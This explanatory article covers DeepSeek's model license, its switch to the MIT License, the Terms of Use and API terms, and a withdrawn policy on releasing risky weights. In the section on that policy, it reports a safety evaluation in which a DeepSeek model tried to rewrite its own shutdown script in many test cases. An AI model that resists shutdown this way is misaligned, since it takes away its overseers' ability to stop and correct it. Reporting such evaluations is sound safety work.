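# The DeepSeek Model License and the Terms of Use for DeepSeek's API and Chat App

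## Which document governs the weights, the API and the chat app

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou, China, that develops large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It publishes models for anyone to download and also runs them on its own servers. The public can use the hosted models through a chat app and website, and software developers can pay to connect their own programs to them.

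The rules for using a DeepSeek model depend on which model it is and how a person gets access to it. DeepSeek released its downloadable weights under its own license, which listed forbidden uses, until January 2025, when it switched to the standard MIT License, which forbids none. The Terms of Use cover the chat app, and the Open Platform Terms of Service cover the API. Both restrict use, and DeepSeek has revised them over the years.

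### Weights, APIs and distillation

A trained language model is, for practical purposes, a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. Anyone with the files that store the weights and enough computing power can run the model without DeepSeek's help, or train it further to change how it behaves.

An application programming interface, or API, lets a developer use the model without receiving its weights. The developer's program sends text over the internet to DeepSeek's servers, which run the model and send back an answer. The chat app works the same way, except that a person types the text. DeepSeek's contracts use the word "Inputs" for what is sent to the model and "Outputs" for what it returns.

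A license covers the model files, and a contract covers the hosted service. A license is permission from the owner of the rights. Once someone has the file, the owner can't stop them from running the model by closing an account or switching off a server, and often doesn't know who is running it. In its own license, DeepSeek (2023) made the copyright permission "perpetual" and "irrevocable", subject to the license's conditions. A contract for a hosted service covers a continuing relationship that the provider can end. In the current Terms of Use, DeepSeek (2026) grants only a "revocable" right to use the service and may suspend accounts and change or withdraw features. Ropes & Gray's *DeepSeek Legal Considerations for Enterprise Users* (2025) made the same distinction for business customers: they can run some versions locally without storing data on DeepSeek's cloud, while users of the app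 or web chatbot face "sweeping terms".

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it performs similarly, complicates this division. DeepSeek has done this with its own R1 model, publishing smaller distilled versions built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation can be done without the original model's weights, using a large enough collection of its answers, so the terms under which a person obtains those answers matter a good deal.

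Under the DeepSeek License, a model trained on the original model's output counts as a "Derivative", and the use restrictions apply to it too. The Open Platform Terms of 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025) expressly let API customers train other models on Outputs and attach no such restrictions to the resulting model. Two developers could therefore train on identical text but have different obligations to DeepSeek, because one generated the text on a private machine and the other bought it through the API.

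### One model by three routes

DeepSeek-V3, for example, was originally released under the older license. DeepSeek (2024) added the license file to the model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 26 December 2024. The license text was fourteen months old by then. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalog of software licenses, matches it to V3's model license file.

A company that downloads V3 and runs it on its own servers needs to consult only the two licenses in the download. A contributor to *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, pointed out that DeepSeek put the accompanying code of V2 and V3 under the MIT License and the models under its own license. The Terms of Use do not apply, since they cover services such as websites, apps and APIs. They do list "model weights and parameters" among the things in which DeepSeek holds all rights, but that clause concerns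 the service and is hard to read as taking back a permission that DeepSeek had already given to people who downloaded the files.

A developer who uses DeepSeek's API must follow both the Terms of Use, which apply to every user of DeepSeek's services, and the Open Platform Terms, which add rules for developers. One account serves both the API and the chat service, so every developer registers under the Terms of Use. Only the Terms of Use apply to someone who just uses the chat app. If a developer builds a product on the API, DeepSeek makes the developer responsible for reaching an agreement with the product's customers and for policing what they do.

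The third route runs through another company. Because anyone can download V3, a cloud provider can run it on its own machines and sell access. Its customers then accept the provider's contract, to which DeepSeek is not a party, and DeepSeek's service terms do not apply. The license still reaches those customers indirectly. DeepSeek defined "Distribution" to include offering the model as a hosted service, so a host has to meet much the same conditions as someone who hands out copies of the files:

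- Under clause 4a, it must put the restrictions on use into its customer agreement as an enforceable provision, and tell customers that the model is subject to them.
- Under clause 5, it must require its users to comply with those restrictions.
- Under clause 4b, it must give a copy of the license to "Third Party recipients" of the model.

It is debatable whether clause 4b applies to hosting. A customer who only sends prompts never receives the model, but the license defines Distribution to include sharing the model through remote access. A cautious host would link to the license to avoid the question.

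DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, whose only condition is that all copies or substantial portions of the software include the copyright and permission notice. A host that keeps the weights on its own servers doesn't give its customers a copy, so it apparently doesn't have to give them the notice.

Two large Chinese hosts, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud, tell customers different things about which license applies. In *开源模型协议条款说明*, a page explaining the licenses of open models, Alibaba Cloud tells customers to comply with the license of whichever model they use. It lists the original V3 under the DeepSeek License, and R1 and later models up to V4 under the MIT License. Tencent Cloud's *Open Source License Statement* (2025) requires any use of the "DeepSeek series" to comply with the code and model licenses of V3. Tencent last updated that statement in June 2025, five months after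 R1 came out under the MIT License. Read literally, it holds R1 customers to restrictions that DeepSeek had already dropped for that model. A host may set stricter terms than the license requires, but this looks more like a general notice that nobody adapted for R1. Both pages give customers notice, but whether the V3 restrictions are also enforceable against them, as clause 4a requires, depends on each host's customer agreement.

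### Which contract prevails

An API developer has to read DeepSeek's Terms of Use together with its Open Platform Terms, and the two do not always match. Where they conflict, the Open Platform Terms prevail, because the Terms of Use give "Specific Terms" for a particular function precedence over the general terms. DeepSeek (2024) labeled the Open Platform Terms "Specific Terms" in the version of 15 May 2024 and switched to "Specific Agreement" in January 2025. The change in wording is probably insignificant, since the User Agreement for the early test version of the chat service had the same rule and used the words "specific agreements".

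The cap on damages in the Open Platform Terms takes precedence over the one in the Terms of Use because the Open Platform Terms are the more specific contract. Suppose a developer has spent $40 on the API in the past year. The Terms of Use cap DeepSeek's liability at the greater of the fees paid or $100, which here is $100. The Open Platform Terms cap it at the fees consumed over twelve months, which is $40. The $40 cap therefore applies, unless the applicable law overrides it.

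Precedence matters only where the documents conflict. Where the Open Platform Terms don't cover a subject, the general Terms of Use apply, and since January 2025 the Open Platform Terms have left out a lot. The 2024 version was nearly self-contained, with its own account registration rules, a list of fourteen prohibited activities and another of ten kinds of prohibited content. DeepSeek removed both lists from the 2025 version and referred developers to the conduct rules in the Terms of Use. A developer who reads only the Open Platform Terms will miss most of DeepSeek's prohibitions, which still apply.

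### The versions and their dates

| Date | Document | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2023 | DeepSeek License, version 1.0 | Weights of models released before R1, including the original V3 |
| 23 October 2023 | User Agreement | The chat service during its alpha test, an early trial by application |
| 15 May 2024 | Terms of Use | DeepSeek's services in general, including the chat app |
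| 15 May 2024 | Open Platform Terms | The API |
| 20 January 2025 | MIT License for R1 | Weights of R1 |
| 20 January 2025 | Open Platform Terms, revised | The API; customers may now distill from Outputs |
| 25 March 2025 | MIT License for V3-0324 | Weights of the updated V3 |
| 27 March 2026 | Terms of Use, revised | DeepSeek's services in general, with a parallel UK text |
| 22 April 2026, effective 29 April | Open Platform Terms for the UK | The API for developers in the UK |

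A new version of the Terms of Use replaces the old one for everyone who keeps using the service, while a new license applies only to the release that carries it. DeepSeek (2025) announced V3-0324 in March 2025 under the MIT License, "just like DeepSeek-R1", but this did not change the license for the V3 weights released in December 2024. Alibaba Cloud still lists those weights under the older license alongside V4. Two models with nearly the same name can therefore have quite different license conditions.

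The history of the Terms of Use is less certain than that of the API contract because the dated texts are almost two years apart. It is unclear whether DeepSeek issued another version in between, for instance when it revised the Open Platform Terms in January 2025. Those revised API terms have lasted longer and, outside the UK, were still listed in DeepSeek's index of policies in June 2026.

### The companies behind the name

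The legal entities that "DeepSeek" refers to vary between documents. In the October 2023 license, the name means two research companies, one in Beijing and one in Hangzhou, "and/or any of their affiliates". Both companies have "Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Technology Research" in their names. DeepSeek named the same two companies and their affiliates in its User Agreement at the time.

By May 2024 the API contract named a different pair of companies, Beijing DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. and Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd., again with affiliates. The January 2025 version kept both but listed the Hangzhou company first. The March 2026 Terms of Use and both UK contracts name only the Hangzhou company. The copyright line in the MIT License attached to R1 reads only "DeepSeek".

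The service contracts no longer name the research companies, though "affiliates" may still have covered them in 2024 and 2025. On the licensing side, Tencent Cloud still credited the models to the Hangzhou research company in June 2025, under a slightly different translation of its name. For an API customer outside the UK, the general contract is with one company, while the overlapping specific contract is with two companies and unnamed affiliates.

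### How DeepSeek changes the terms

The DeepSeek License has no clause that lets the company amend it. Clause 7 is titled "Updates and Runtime Restrictions", but it reserves only DeepSeek's right to restrict use that violates the license. Someone who downloaded V3 in December 2024 can keep relying on the license text that came with it.

Users of the services have no such stability. They accept the terms by clicking or ticking a box or, under the Open Platform Terms, simply by using the API, and DeepSeek can later revise the terms and post the new version on its website. Under the 2023 User Agreement and the 2024 API terms, users also agreed in advance to any change DeepSeek might make at any time. DeepSeek dropped that clause in January 2025 and listed reasons for which it might revise the terms, such as better service or changes in the law, but the list is too broad to constrain it much.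 A new version still replaces the old once DeepSeek announces it, continued use still counts as acceptance, and a user who disagrees must still stop using the service immediately.

Under the Terms of Use, DeepSeek will promptly notify users, on the site or by email, if a change to the service may "greatly affect" their rights. The threshold is lower in the API terms, which cover changes that "may affect" those rights and also require prominent notice of price adjustments that significantly affect customers. DeepSeek does not promise the same notice for changes to the contract itself in any version of the terms, so a careful customer has to keep checking the website. The Terms of Use also state that they do not affect consumer rights that cannot legally be waived.

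Developers in the UK get slightly more time. Revisions to DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026) take effect seven days after release, which matches the gap between that document's two dates. The delay does not apply to the general contract, DeepSeek's *DSeek Terms of Use* (2026), in which a new version still replaces the old one upon announcement.

### "DSeek" in the United Kingdom

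Both UK contracts call the company and its products "DSeek", although the legal entity is still Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. Apart from the name, the UK Terms of Use have nearly the same wording as the general version, and the same date. The UK API terms differ more from the January 2025 version. Besides the seven-day delay, they require developers to make their own end users comply with the Terms of Use, and they add detailed rules on how developers may refer to the brand.

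The company has also sought to protect the shorter name. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2025/049* (2025) lists an application by the Hangzhou company for "DSeek", filed on 25 November 2025, covering chatbots and other AI software. A second application followed on 8 July 2026. Its list of goods, published in the Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/029* (2026), is far longer and includes smart rings and humanoid robots. Neither the contracts nor the applications explain the different name.

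## The DeepSeek License and its replacement by the MIT License

DeepSeek's license closely follows CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the license for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Long stretches match word for word, so DeepSeek almost certainly worked from that license or a closely related one. RAIL stands for Responsible AI License. Licenses in this family let anyone use and share a model for free but prohibit certain uses. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, the Stable Diffusion license was itself adapted from the license of BLOOM, an open language model.

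### What the license permits

Clause 2 grants a copyright license that lets anyone copy, display, sublicense and distribute the model, modified versions of it and the accompanying code, worldwide and free of charge. Clause 3 adds a patent license, so that DeepSeek can't give the model away and then sue people for using a patented technique the model depends on. Anyone who sues, claiming that the model infringes a patent, loses the patent license but keeps the copyright license.

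Both grants allow commercial use. The patent clause covers selling the model, clause 4 covers offering it as "software-as-a-service", and clause 12 lets a distributor charge for support or a warranty. DeepSeek set no fee, registration requirement or limit on the number of users.

Under clause 4, a company that distributes the model must pass on the use restrictions and the license text, mark the files it has changed, and keep the existing copyright notices. Clause 4e lets it put its own terms on a modified version, as long as the use restrictions still apply.

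Under clause 6, DeepSeek claims no rights in the Outputs "except as set forth herein". The user is accountable for them and may not use them in a way that breaks the license. Someone who runs V2 at home to write a novel owes DeepSeek nothing for the text, but would breach the license by using the text to defame someone.

Clause 7 reserves DeepSeek's right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise". For downloaded weights, "remotely" has little practical meaning, because DeepSeek can't reach a copy on a private machine. "Otherwise" might cover asking a website to take down a copy.

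In Clause 9, DeepSeek warns that the model may contain personal information and copyrighted works, since a language model can memorize parts of its training text. DeepSeek makes the user an "independent personal information processor", which in Chinese data law means a party that decides for itself why and how to handle personal information. The user must find a lawful basis for handling it and bears the risk alone. DeepSeek licenses only the rights it holds.

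### The eleven restrictions

Attachment A lists the prohibited uses. The grouping in this table is not in the license, which gives them as a plain list.

| Kind | What DeepSeek prohibits | In CreativeML Open RAIL-M? |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | Breaking national or international law, or infringing other people's rights and interests | Yes, without the part on other people's rights |
| Law and regulation | Generating or spreading "inappropriate content", subject to regulatory requirements | No |
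| Military | Military use "in any way" | No |
| Harm to people | Exploiting or harming minors | Yes |
| Harm to people | Spreading provably false information in order to harm others | Yes |
| Harm to people | Generating or spreading personal information without authorization or for unreasonable use | Only if the information could be used to harm someone |
| Harm to people | Defaming, disparaging or harassing others | Yes |
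| Harm to people | Exploiting a group's vulnerabilities, such as age, to distort a member's behavior harmfully | Yes |
| Decisions and discrimination | Fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights or create binding obligations | Yes |
| Decisions and discrimination | Discriminating against or harming people over their social behavior or personality, known or predicted | Yes |
| Decisions and discrimination | Discriminating on legally protected grounds | Yes |

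DeepSeek added two restrictions and dropped two, so both licenses have eleven. The additions are bans on military use and on "inappropriate content". The military ban is the broadest restriction on the list. Most of the others require some harm or bad purpose, but this one would stop an army from using V2 even for harmless tasks such as translating menus. The ban on "inappropriate content" is the vaguest. Chinese law governs the license, so China's content rules are a natural way to interpret the phrase, but a user elsewhere could argue that the "applicable" requirements mentioned in the license are the local ones.

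The CompVis license had also banned medical advice and the interpretation of medical results, along with uses in the justice system, law enforcement, immigration and asylum, such as predicting that someone will commit fraud. DeepSeek left out both bans, possibly because people often ask chatbots medical and legal questions but rarely ask image generators. A police force could therefore use V2 for work that the CompVis license prohibited, provided that it complied with the law and with the clauses on discrimination and automated decisions.

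DeepSeek kept a ban on automated decisions that also covers those that create or modify "a binding, enforceable obligation", which could affect ordinary businesses. Read literally, the ban includes a sales bot that concludes contracts without a human.

DeepSeek made fewer changes outside Attachment A. The definitions of Output, Distribution and Derivatives are the same, as are clauses 4, 5 and 6. In clauses 2 and 3, only DeepSeek grants rights, whereas every contributor to the model did under the Stable Diffusion license. DeepSeek also removed the lines in clause 7 that let the licensor update the model electronically or alter its output, and that required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Without those lines, someone who downloaded V2 can keep running the same files indefinitely. Clause 9, on personal information, and clause 14, on governing law and courts, are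 new. The remaining clauses, on trademarks, warranty and liability, are nearly unchanged apart from the numbering.

### A model trained on 100,000 dialogues

If a firm downloads DeepSeek-V2, has it generate 100,000 customer-service dialogues, and trains its own chatbot on them, the chatbot is very probably a "Derivative of the Model", even though it contains none of V2's weights.

DeepSeek defined that term to include a model created by transferring patterns from the original's weights, parameters, activations or output in order "to cause the other model to perform similarly". The definition expressly mentions training on synthetic data that the original generated. The firm transferred patterns of V2's output when it trained on the dialogues, and its purpose was to make a chatbot that answers customers as V2 does.

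The definition depends on the purpose of the training, not the number of dialogues. If the firm used the same 100,000 dialogues to train a filter that separates complaints from compliments, it would not be imitating V2, and the filter would probably fall outside the definition. A chatbot that learned 1% of its behavior from V2 and the rest from human agents is harder to classify, because the license doesn't specify what degree of similarity counts as "similarly".

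If the chatbot is a Derivative, the firm has the same duties as a company that hosts V3, so its customer contracts must include the eleven restrictions as an enforceable provision. The firm can otherwise choose its own terms and price. It can't sell the chatbot to a defense ministry, even to answer soldiers' questions about their pensions. A customer who fine-tunes the chatbot and resells it has to pass on the restrictions too. SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide* interprets the parent license the same way: a company that fine-tunes Stable Diffusion may change the license of its custom model but must keep the use restrictions.

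If the firm published the dialogues, the license might not bind a second firm that found them online and trained on them. The second firm may never have accepted the license, and DeepSeek claims almost no rights in the text itself, so DeepSeek would probably have no grounds to sue.

If the first firm had generated the dialogues with R1 instead, it probably wouldn't even have to include the copyright notice with its chatbot. The MIT License doesn't define derivatives, and a chatbot trained on R1's text does not obviously contain a copy or "substantial portion" of R1. The license also wouldn't prevent the firm from selling the chatbot to the defense ministry.

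### Enforcing restrictions on downloaded weights

To enforce the DeepSeek License, DeepSeek would first have to find out about a violation, which is unlikely if the user runs the model privately. It would then need a legal claim. Whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled in many countries, because a training process, not a human author, produces them. If copyright does not protect them, DeepSeek would have to show that the user entered into a contract by downloading or using the files.

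In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Mitchell (2023) examined the BigScience license, whose clauses on passing on the restrictions also appear in DeepSeek's. Clause 4a requires a developer to make the restrictions enforceable but not to enforce them, and it doesn't specify who else can. If a company hosts an improved V2 and a customer uses it to harass someone, it is unclear whether the victim or DeepSeek can sue the customer, or whether the company must. By default, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and only the owner of the rights can sue for infringement.

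People whom a contract is meant to benefit can sometimes enforce it even if they aren't parties to it. Mitchell pointed to a lawsuit in which the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, argued that as a buyer of Vizio televisions it could enforce the license of the software inside them. Clause 5 has a similar gap. Developers must "require" their users to comply, but the clause doesn't state that users must agree to anything or specify what a developer must do about a violation.

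Mitchell still thought that a credible threat of legal action could deter people, at least those who read the terms and know that someone could find them and hold them to account. Established companies fit that description much better than anonymous harassers do. The restrictions were therefore probably weakest against the users most likely to cause deliberate harm. The military ban may be an exception, since defense contractors are easy to identify and have lawyers who read licenses.

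Supporters of open source object to such lists even when the lists are effective, partly because they believe the author of a tool shouldn't decide which lawful purposes it serves. They also object on practical grounds. A cautious company may avoid a model if it can't tell what "inappropriate content" means, and a product that combines several models has to satisfy several lists. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, does not accept licenses that exclude fields of use, so ScanCode LicenseDB classifies DeepSeek's license as "source-available".

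DeepSeek argued in the license's preamble that it could combine openness with responsibility by restricting only "very specific scenarios" and leaving everything else free. This is partly right, since a developer who foresees abuse and releases a model anyway can at least deny abusers what Mitchell called the "legal comfort of MIT terms". But Mitchell also said that a license seriously meant to prevent abuse would require developers to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations, and would give victims the right to enforce them too. DeepSeek's license, published nine months later, contained none of these provisions, so it did more to state disapproval of certain uses than to prevent them.

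### The switch of 20 January 2025

DeepSeek dropped the license when it released R1. In its English announcement, DeepSeek (2025) told developers to "distill & commercialize freely". DeepSeek explained the change in a longer press release, published in translation by Geopolitechs as *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*. It had introduced its own license "drawing on industry best practices", but had learned that "non-standard open-source licenses may increase the cognitive burden on developers".

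DeepSeek justified the change on grounds of convenience, without claiming that the restrictions had failed or that military use had become acceptable. In the press release, it also advertised that the MIT License allows commercial use and requires no application, but the old license had already allowed commercial use without one. The main effect of the change was to remove the restrictions in Attachment A and the duty to pass them on.

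Developers lost the DeepSeek License's patent clause in the change to the MIT License, which has none. A company that uses R1 therefore has to argue that permission to use and sell the software implies permission under DeepSeek's patents. The MIT License also has no counterpart to Clause 9, but data protection law still applies to whoever runs the model.

### Which models carry which license

| Model | License for the weights |
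|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | DeepSeek License |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek License |
| DeepSeek-V3, original release | DeepSeek License |
| DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero | MIT |
| Four distilled R1 models based on Qwen | MIT, with Apache 2.0 for the Qwen original |
| Two distilled R1 models based on Llama | MIT, with Meta's license for the Llama original |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | MIT |
| DeepSeek-V4 | MIT |

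According to the press release, DeepSeek's repositories, "including model weights", would now "uniformly" adopt the MIT License. This wording could cover the older models, but Alibaba Cloud's list of licenses suggests that at least the original V3 kept its old license. A May 2026 record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, also quoted the old license, though that record may have been out of date. The press release is therefore not a reliable basis for using V2 or the first V3 for a purpose listed in Attachment A. R1 is simpler because its license file had not changed between its release and April 2025, according to the file's history in DeepSeek's repository.

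DeepSeek built the six distilled models on other companies' weights, and it can't waive those companies' conditions by applying the MIT License. Four started from Qwen2.5 models under the Apache 2.0 license, which is permissive and includes a patent grant. The other two started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3, whose licenses require users to follow an acceptable use policy that restricts military use, among other things, and require very large companies to ask Meta for a separate license. DeepSeek promoted the 32B and 70B versions as equals of OpenAI's o1-mini. The 32B model comes from Qwen and the 70B model from Llama, so a defense contractor choosing between them would face Meta's use restrictions only on the 70B model.

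### Conditions for withholding future models

The MIT License applies only to models that DeepSeek chooses to release. On 3 December 2026 the company posted a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, which set conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models. According to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, the document was gone from DeepSeek's website the next day, although users had saved copies. The article gave no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek has withdrawn the policy or is revising it.

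The policy separates hosting a model from publishing its weights, and approval for the first does not imply approval for the second. DeepSeek would rate each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. A detailed account by 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes three levels:

- **L1:** The model ranks below the strongest open-weight model in that area. DeepSeek may release it after a routine assessment.
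- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the frontier models. DeepSeek must analyze how close it comes to certain "red lines", apply safeguards, test it without the filters that protect the hosted version, consider a phased release, and get approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the frontier models. DeepSeek must withhold the weights unless the analysis finds a safety margin, which it records internally.

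The separate test exists because the filters run on DeepSeek's servers and are not included in the download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported an evaluation by the safety organization Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the filters and 12% with them.

These conditions leave DeepSeek a lot of discretion. The levels have no fixed numerical limits and depend on what competitors have released, so a model that is L2 today could be L1 once another company publishes something stronger. Releases at L2 and above need approval from a committee of at least seven people from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal, product and other teams. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) noted that the committee can invite outside experts, but it does not have to. DeepSeek also did not commit to publishing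 its full safety-margin analyses for L3 models.

One of the safeguards is hard to reconcile with the MIT License. According to 程, the measures for open-weight releases include a license agreement and acceptable-use terms that cover the harms in all four areas, but the MIT License covers none of them. DeepSeek may have meant the terms of its hosted services, or it may be planning to attach use restrictions to some weights again. ChinaTechNews described its open weights as "primarily" under the MIT License, which doesn't show which explanation is right. The policy also requires every release to include a model card that gives the license terms, so developers will be able to check each new model. If DeepSeek withholds a model's weights, developers can use the model only through DeepSeek's hosted services, under the contracts for the app and API.

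## What users of the app and API may and may not do

DeepSeek has relaxed the rules for its hosted models considerably since 2023. Users may now use the app for commercial work and train other models on its Outputs, which they own. The remaining restrictions are a list of banned content, a ban on attacking the service, and a few clauses so broad that DeepSeek could use them to object to almost anything.

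### Banned content

In the User Agreement for the alpha test, DeepSeek told users not to enter text that would lead the model to produce twelve kinds of illegal content. The list included subverting state power, overthrowing the socialist system, insulting martyrs, promoting "feudal superstitions" and inciting unlawful assemblies.

Nine of the twelve kinds of prohibited content correspond, in the same order, to the nine that China's State Council banned from websites in Article 15 of its Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services (2000). DeepSeek added three, concerning martyrs, unlawful assemblies and damage to international relations. A Chinese provider must keep such content off its service, so the list largely passed DeepSeek's own legal duties on to its users.

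Another list covered "unfriendly dialogue", such as cursing people or disparaging them for their occupation, region or health. DeepSeek also told users not to evade its filters with garbled characters, "variants" or "harmonies". "Harmonies" is probably a mistranslation of the Chinese for homophones, which people in China often substitute for censored words.

In the API terms of May 2024, DeepSeek replaced these lists with ten content bans, which survive almost word for word in the current Terms of Use. Users may not generate or promote content, or a chatbot, that:

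- is hateful, discriminatory, defamatory or vulgar
- bullies or deliberately provokes someone, or may threaten, embarrass or upset them
- is sexually explicit
- promotes violence or terrorism, or gives instructions for a crime
- exploits or harms minors, or presents a persona of someone under 18
- impersonates a public figure or another person without their explicit consent or a label such as "parody"

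Read literally, these bans cover a lot of ordinary writing. A novelist can't use the app to write a sex scene, and someone drafting a breakup letter risks breaking the rule against content that may upset another person. A reading app for children can't have a ten-year-old narrator. DeepSeek is unlikely to pursue these cases, but it has made no exception for fiction or private correspondence.

The current list doesn't mention political content, but users must still obey "laws and regulations" and "regulatory policies", and Chinese law governs the contract. If someone in Canada asked the app to write a leaflet for a protest that is illegal in China, DeepSeek could argue that this broke the rules, and the user could reply that Canadian law allows it. The wording doesn't settle who is right.

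### Military use, rival products and commercial work

| Subject | User Agreement, alpha test | API terms, May 2024 | Terms of Use, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content, such as subverting state power | Ban | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Sexual, violent or abusive content | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Military use, weapons and critical infrastructure | No specific rule | Ban | Ban on "dangerous purposes" only |
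| Building competing products | Ban, unless the law forbids such a restriction | Ban, with the same exception | No specific rule |
| Commercial use | Only with authorization | No general limit | No general limit |
| Training other models on Outputs | No specific rule | No specific rule | Express permission |
| Removing AI labels | Ban, unless DeepSeek consents or there is a legitimate basis | Ban, with the same exceptions | Ban without exceptions |
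| Important decisions about people | No specific rule | No specific rule | Human review |

The May 2024 API terms also contained fourteen bans on conduct. One covered "high-risk activities that may cause physical damage", with examples including warfare, weapons development, controlled substances and operating transport or energy infrastructure. Others covered gambling, academic dishonesty, passing off a chatbot's answers as a human's, and building products that compete with DeepSeek's. The Terms of Use of the same date limited the app to non-commercial use, as the alpha agreement had.

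None of these rules appears in the March 2026 Terms of Use, which instead prohibit "dangerous purposes" that may seriously harm health, society or the economy, or that violate "scientific and technological ethics". The new ban depends more on how dangerous the particular use is than on the industry. An electricity company that wanted help running its grid had reason to worry about the 2024 wording, but now has a problem only if the use itself is dangerous. An army still can't use the API to design a bomb, but it may apparently use it to translate menus, which the DeepSeek License forbids it to do with V2.

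Businesses can also use the app for paid work. A consultant may write a client's report with it, but may not resell access to the service without DeepSeek's permission.

Two vague clauses could still cause trouble for a business. One prohibits using algorithms, data or platforms for "monopolistic and unfair competition". The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that this could even rule out benchmarking, which means measuring a model's performance against others. The other clause prohibits uses that may harm DeepSeek's "rights and interests". The firm advised users to expect broad interpretations.

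A separate clause on sanctions and export controls restricts who can use the service and what they can send to it. Users must guarantee that nobody will use it in a comprehensively sanctioned country or for the benefit of a party on an applicable restricted list. Their Inputs may not include material that needs an export license. An aerospace engineer who pastes controlled technical data into the chat window therefore breaches the contract, in addition to any offense under export law. The clause refers only to "applicable" laws, so users have to work out which countries' rules apply to them.

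DeepSeek probably made most of these changes to the Terms of Use around 20 January 2025, when it released R1. In the R1 press release, which Geopolitechs translated, DeepSeek said it had updated the user agreement for its online products to allow distillation. By the end of that month, Ropes & Gray was quoting the "dangerous purposes" ban and noting that users owned their Outputs. The firm's advice to businesses didn't mention a non-commercial limit or a ban on competing products, which would have been a strange omission if either had still applied. This evidence is indirect, however, and DeepSeek could have removed those two rules and the named military ban at any point between May 2024 and March 2026.

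### AI labels and human review

Anyone who publishes Outputs must check their accuracy and clearly label them as AI-generated. DeepSeek has required this since the alpha test. It sets no minimum amount of AI text, so someone who uses the app only to correct the commas in a blog post should, strictly speaking, label the post when publishing it.

DeepSeek also puts its own labels on content within the platform, which users may not "delete, alter, forge, conceal, or attempt to circumvent". The first four verbs match China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, which forbid anyone to do these things "maliciously". DeepSeek's terms omit the word "maliciously" and no longer include the exceptions in its earlier terms. A newspaper that cropped the label out of a screenshot to fit a column would violate the contract even if the article said the text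 came from a chatbot.

A person must review Outputs used for decisions with a "legal or material impact" on people, such as decisions about credit, education, jobs, housing, insurance or medical care. A landlord may ask the app to rank applicants for a flat, but a person has to review the ranking, and the landlord alone is liable for the result. DeepSeek doesn't specify how thorough the review must be or whether the reviewer needs any expertise, so a landlord who glances at the list and approves it has arguably complied.

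This rule is hard to reconcile with another sentence in the same part of the terms, where DeepSeek states that Outputs "shall not form the basis for your further actions or omissions". Taken literally, that sentence would forbid anyone to act on an answer, even the landlord with a careful reviewer. It makes more sense as a disclaimer than as a rule, since the next sentence makes users responsible for decisions they base on Outputs.

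### Owning Outputs and training on them

During the alpha test, DeepSeek claimed every right the law allowed in the service's outputs, except those the law gave to someone else. In the May 2024 API terms, DeepSeek let customers keep their rights in the text they submitted but didn't clearly state who owned the answers. It claimed the text it "provided" on the platform, which might have included the answers.

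Since January 2025, DeepSeek has assigned to API customers its rights, "if any", in their Outputs. Many countries require a human author for copyright, so there may be nothing to assign. In that case, the clause mainly assures customers that DeepSeek will not claim the text for itself. The current Terms of Use contain the same assignment, along with a warning that other users may receive similar answers. A company that generates a slogan with the app can't rely on the assignment to stop a competitor from using a nearly identical one.

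The permission to distill first appeared in the same API terms. According to the R1 press release, API customers also got access to R1's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer, so they could train a model to imitate the reasoning as well as the answer.

The permission to train on Outputs is now hard to reconcile with two bans in the Terms of Use. Users may not reverse-engineer the service or try to discover its models "in any way", and they may not capture or copy its content, including with "robots, spiders, or other automatic setups". Distillation usually requires far more answers than anyone could copy by hand. The Terms of Use allow training on Outputs only if it complies with the rest of the contract, so the permission would allow little if the copying ban were read strictly.

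That reading is implausible for API customers, because a script that sends questions and saves the answers is using an API normally. DeepSeek also lists copying as an example of activities "to steal network data", and customers who save text that DeepSeek has assigned to them are not stealing it. If the two documents conflict, the API terms prevail, and they include the permission but not the bans.

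Unlike using the API, running a script that collects thousands of answers from the chat website probably violates the ban on automated copying, even though the user owns each answer and may train on it. A developer who wants to distill a DeepSeek model should therefore use the paid API.

The ban on reverse engineering doesn't cover ordinary distillation, because training a model to imitate R1's answers doesn't reveal R1's weights. It would cover an attempt to calculate some of the weights from carefully chosen queries, as researchers have done with other companies' commercial models. DeepSeek would struggle to apply the clause on unfair competition to a rival's training, because it has expressly allowed that training.

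A startup can use answers it bought from DeepSeek to build a rival chatbot, whereas OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models.

### Developers' duty to police their customers

API developers are responsible for their customers' behavior as well as their own. In the 2024 terms, they promised not to "permit" end users to do anything on the two lists of bans. In the January 2025 terms, DeepSeek described its API as a "neutral, basic model technology" whose final purpose it can't determine. It left developers to set rules for their end users and "regulate and manage" those users' activity.

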